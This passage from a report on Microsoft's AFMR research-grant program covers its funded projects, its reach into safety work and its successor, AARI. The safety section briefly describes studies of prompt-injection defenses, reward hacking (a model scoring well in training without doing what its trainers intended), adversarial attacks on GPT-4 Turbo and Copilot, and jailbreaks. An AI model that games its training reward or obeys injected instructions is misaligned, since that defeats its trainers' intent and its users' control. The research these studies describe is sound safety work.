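AFMR participants could also work with the weights of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Microsoft called the model open source. Harrington and Vermeulen note that it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, but anyone who accepted Meta's license could download the weights.

The largest version has 70 billion weights, few enough to fit on two leading data-center processors. An AFMR team could rent these processors with its credits, examine the model's internal workings, fine-tune it, and keep a copy after January 31. Other scientists could later repeat the work on exactly the same model.

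Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, and examining its internals could not show how GPT-4 worked. A team could develop a method on Llama 2 and test through the API whether the method's predictions held for GPT-4, but it could not confirm the explanation directly. Meta also kept Llama 2's training data private, so even researchers who had the weights could not inspect the data.

### Company selection and other programs

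Even when a company gives researchers generous access, it still chooses what research they can do. Harrington and Vermeulen report that Anthropic gave ten researchers access to its models through the NAIRR pilot for work related to climate change, but excluded evaluations of its model Claude. They also report that researchers had the impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into that company's programs.

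In 2022 Liang, who later led Stanford's MS-TAP project, and colleagues proposed an outside board to review requests for access. Researchers would submit their goals, the access they needed and an ethics statement. The board would then advise the company, which would make the final decision. Microsoft's internal review for AFMR had no such outside check. European law goes further for large online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, they can refuse an approved request for data only on limited grounds, such as a serious security risk. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European research groups, have used the act to request data from Microsoft about how the public uses Copilot, its AI assistant.

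AFMR's grants were large compared with other programs for studying AI risks. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which focuses on responsible deployment, risks and effects on society, offers up to $1,000 in API credits to use within 12 months. That is a twentieth of AFMR's maximum. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, both nonprofit organizations and universities can apply, and the company reviews applications every three months. Researchers must follow OpenAI's usage policies but can appeal if it suspends them by mistake. Anthropic's program for outside safety research also offered $1,000 in 2024 and did not allow fine-tuning.

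Companies have since been more generous to scientists who use AI as a tool. University of British Columbia's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) lists a maximum of $20,000 in API credits, the same as AFMR's, and Anthropic's *AI for Science program* describes a focus on biology and the life sciences. OpenAI's *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers* announced a much larger program in July 2026, which will start with 10,000 academics and expand to 100,000 through 2027. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that participants can invite up to four colleagues from their institution. Participants receive ChatGPT workspaces for their scientific work, whereas AFMR's 2023 call also invited academics to study the models themselves.

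## What the funded research produced, and how the program ended

By March 2024 AFMR had grown to 200 projects at universities in 15 countries, according to Microsoft. Microsoft gave a similar figure in a video description, which mentioned nearly 200 projects at 80 research institutions. When Microsoft Research revised the AFMR page in December 2025, the page's list of collaborators had about 120 names from 17 countries and Hong Kong. The list is a rough guide, since it includes one medical center twice and a "University of Farmstead" that does not appear to exist.

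Microsoft's acceptance rate for the first public call could have been well below half, even though the call drew nearly 400 proposals and the program reported 200 projects. The proposals had all arrived by September 12, 2023, while the project total dates from six months later and includes projects that came by other routes. Microsoft's project lists include the four publicized pilot projects, which began before the call, and grants from the separate call for Minority Serving Institutions. Four more projects are marked as collaborations with an initiative called the AICE Accelerator.

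### The nine research areas

Microsoft Research sorted the projects into nine areas, each under one of the program's three goals. Its project lists have more than 220 entries in total, including a few repeats. It was still revising some of the lists in August 2025.

| Research area | Program goal | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Model advancement | Align AI with human goals | 42 |
| Benchmarks, evaluation and measurement | Align AI with human goals | 39 |
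| Multimodal learning (images, sound and video as well as text) | Align AI with human goals | 14 |
| Responsible AI | Align AI with human goals | 11 |
| Cognition and societal benefits | Improve human interactions | 60 |
| Multicultural analysis and empowerment | Improve human interactions | 14 |
| Creativity and design | Improve human interactions | At least 14 |
| Scientific discovery and innovation | Accelerate discovery | At least 14 |
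| Domain applications | Accelerate discovery | 13 |

Most of the work in the largest area is on health care and education. At Emory University, for example, one team proposed to test how well models could extract information from critical-care notes, and another to test how well they could summarize radiology reports.

### Oxford: whose preferences models learn

Among the projects Microsoft publicized, the University of Oxford's was the most relevant to alignment. Companies train chatbots partly on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. Hannah Rose Kirk, a doctoral student, and Scott Hale, the principal investigator, reviewed 95 papers and found that this feedback usually came from small groups who did not represent the wider population. Kirk gave the example of a model that assumes a white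 dress and roses when someone asks for help planning a wedding.

Kirk and Hale then collected broader feedback in a dataset called PRISM. They surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about how often they used language models and what they wanted from them, such as factual accuracy or answers that reflected their own values. The same people then held live conversations with various models and rated the replies. The researchers had planned on more than 35 countries and more than 20 models in their proposal, which is summarized in Microsoft's *Cognition and Societal Benefits*. Because the dataset combines survey answers with ratings, other researchers can check whether people give high ratings to what they say they value, and whether people from different places want different things.

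The 1,500 participants average 20 per country, too few to describe most national populations. Ratings also measure what people like, which can include false or harmful answers. If two groups want opposite things from the same model, the data can show the disagreement but not which group the model should follow.

The Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation, which runs one of the main AI conferences, later gave the work an award. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to AFMR. According to the proposal, Microsoft's support would let the team evaluate and train models at a larger scale, which involves using the feedback rather than collecting it.

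### KAIST: a chatbot for essay writing

For KAIST's education project, computer scientist Alice Oh and her colleagues designed a chatbot to answer students' questions about their essays but not to write the essays for them. Over one semester, 213 students used it, and the platform recorded their questions and the changes they made to their essays after reading the replies.

Some students used the chatbot heavily and adopted its suggestions. Oh told Microsoft that many treated it like an "intelligent peer" and some switched between English and their native language. She also pointed out that students often write at night, when no teacher is available.

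These findings describe how students used the chatbot but do not establish that anyone's English improved, which would require a comparison with similar students who wrote without it. The project's stated aim was to study how students used and perceived the tool, so this is more a limit on what others can conclude from the study than a failure of it.

In *Multicultural Analysis and Empowerment*, an AFMR project more closely related to safety, Oh also led a team that proposed a red-teaming dataset, meaning a set of prompts designed to draw out bad answers. The dataset would test how models judge the same actions in different cultures.

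### ERBench: checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as if they were facts. According to Microsoft's list of model-advancement projects, Steven Euijong Whang of KAIST originally proposed to reduce hallucinations by improving software that automatically writes step-by-step reasoning prompts. His project is also associated with ERBench, a test for finding them.

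ERBench uses relational databases, which store facts in linked tables. According to Microsoft's *News and awards*, it checks whether a model's answer is correct and looks for keywords in the model's explanation. For example, a program can turn each row in a table of films and directors into a question, such as whether a certain film's director was born in France, and take the correct answer from a linked table of people. A model that guesses will be right about half the time on such yes-or-no questions. But if its explanation never names the right director, the program can mark the reasoning as wrong even when the answer is right.

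The method is cheap because no person has to write or grade the questions, and API access is enough because it needs only a model's output. Its main weakness is the keyword check, which can accept a nonsensical explanation if it contains the right name. A model's written explanation also may not reflect how it reached the answer, and the test covers only facts that fit in a table.

ERBench tests reliability, which matters for safety when people act on a model's answers, but it does not measure whether a model pursues the aims its users intend. Scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models Whang proposed to study, are now of historical interest, but researchers can still run the same kind of test on newer models.

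### Other results

An MIT team led by Marzyeh Ghassemi tested software that removes patients' names from medical notes before hospitals share them. They put names from 16 sets, which differed by gender, race, popularity and decade, into 100 note templates and ran nine removal methods on the resulting notes. The methods' performance differed significantly with most of these traits, so some patients' privacy is at greater risk because of their names.

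By 2024, Harvard's astronomy project had grown into an international group whose chat application drew on more than 300,000 papers. The group also used GPT-4 to write training examples for smaller models. This got around the limits of API access, since the astronomers could fine-tune and keep the smaller models.

At New York University, Tal Linzen's team studied how well models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Models trained on computer code, such as Codex, did better than models with ten times as many weights. Microsoft has retired Codex, so other scientists can no longer repeat that part of the work on Azure.

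Microsoft listed scores of "related" papers alongside the projects, but their number is a poor measure of what AFMR produced. It listed 19 for a single University of Maryland project on decision-making models, including one about image watermarks. It also listed as an AFMR project SmoothQuant, the compression method that had come out of MIT's work in MS-TAP.

### How much of the program concerned safety

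Microsoft placed 106 of the listed projects, nearly half the total, under its alignment goal. Many had little to do with safety, such as work on quantum chemistry, radar signals and faster ways to run models. Even the 11 entries in Microsoft's *AFMR Responsible AI* included a project on how wireless networks divide their capacity among users.

The project descriptions support a lower estimate. The seven areas other than creativity and scientific discovery have 193 entries. About 27 of them, or 14 percent, are mainly about alignment, harmful output, attacks on models or human oversight. Adding projects on hallucination, bias and overconfidence brings the total to about 49, or 25 percent. These counts are judgments based on short summaries, and another reader's counts could differ by several projects. The creativity and scientific discovery projects are mostly applications, so including them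 would probably lower both percentages.

Some of the 27 addressed central problems in the field. Microsoft's *AFMR Benchmarks Evaluation and Measurement* describes a Duke University team's proposal to test defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. A Stanford team led by Tatsunori Hashimoto planned to study reward hacking, where a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. José Hernández-Orallo's team in Valencia planned to use small models to predict when larger ones would fail, so that people would not have to check every answer.

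In its 2024 annual report, Microsoft counted "hundreds of projects" across AFMR's three goals, listing safety and alignment first. Only some of these were safety projects, probably a quarter at most.

The lists also show that Microsoft accepted some projects that could embarrass it. A team at Kean University proposed to attack GPT-4 Turbo and Microsoft's Copilot with misleading text and images. Georgia Tech researchers set out to audit chatbots on the Azure OpenAI Service for bad mental health advice. Microsoft also funded work that could improve its tools, including a test suite for AutoGen, its software for building AI agents, and a more empathetic version of Copilot. Without the rejected proposals, outsiders cannot tell whether it turned down more threatening ones.

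Limited access affected this work too. The Kean team wanted to examine the models' internal mechanisms "if accessible". Researchers at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, who were studying cultural bias, planned to read the models' internal states if they could, and otherwise to infer what they needed from large numbers of answers.

### The end of AFMR

Microsoft was still promoting AFMR on March 31, 2025, when it released the podcast episode by Huizinga and colleagues. On December 4, 2025, it created a page for a successor, the Agentic AI Research and Innovation initiative (AARI), and by December 15 it had added a paragraph about AARI to the AFMR page. The updated AFMR page still invited academics to write in about a "potential expansion of this initiative".

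Microsoft later added an undated notice that AFMR "has reached its conclusion" and that its pages were being kept as an archive. The notice appeared between June 11 and September 7, 2026, so the program had officially ended by then. Funding may have stopped earlier, since Microsoft had been directing visitors to AARI for at least six months.

When Microsoft closed the program, it cited no outside evaluation and gave no totals for the credits researchers used or the projects they completed.

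### The successor

AARI focuses on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions toward a goal instead of only answering a prompt. Microsoft's *Agentic AI Research and Innovation* (2025) lists three goals for the initiative: valuable applications, a better understanding of how agents work, and safety and responsibility. It also includes an endorsement of AARI by Viegas, who had spoken for AFMR.

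The new initiative is much smaller. Microsoft lists 12 projects at 12 universities, eight in the United States and one each in Germany, India, Singapore and Spain. At least three of the academics had led AFMR projects. One of them, Somak Aditya of IIT Kharagpur, had studied "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and now works on making reasoning models provably safe.

AARI focuses more on safety than AFMR did. Five of its 12 projects appear from their titles to be mainly about safety, including Stanford's on the risks of agents working together and Cornell's on the "psychological security" of agents.

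Microsoft has also published less about AARI's terms. AFMR's first public call had a deadline, eligibility rules and a maximum grant. AARI's page describes the work as "Grand Challenges" but gives no application procedure, eligibility rules or amount of Azure credits, so academics outside the 12 teams cannot learn from it how to join.

Every AARI project pairs a university researcher with a named Microsoft researcher. AFMR grantees could work with Microsoft scientists, but the 2023 call did not require it. In this respect AARI is closer to MS-TAP, in which Microsoft employees joined a few selected university teams. None of the historically Black colleges and universities that took part in AFMR is among the 12.
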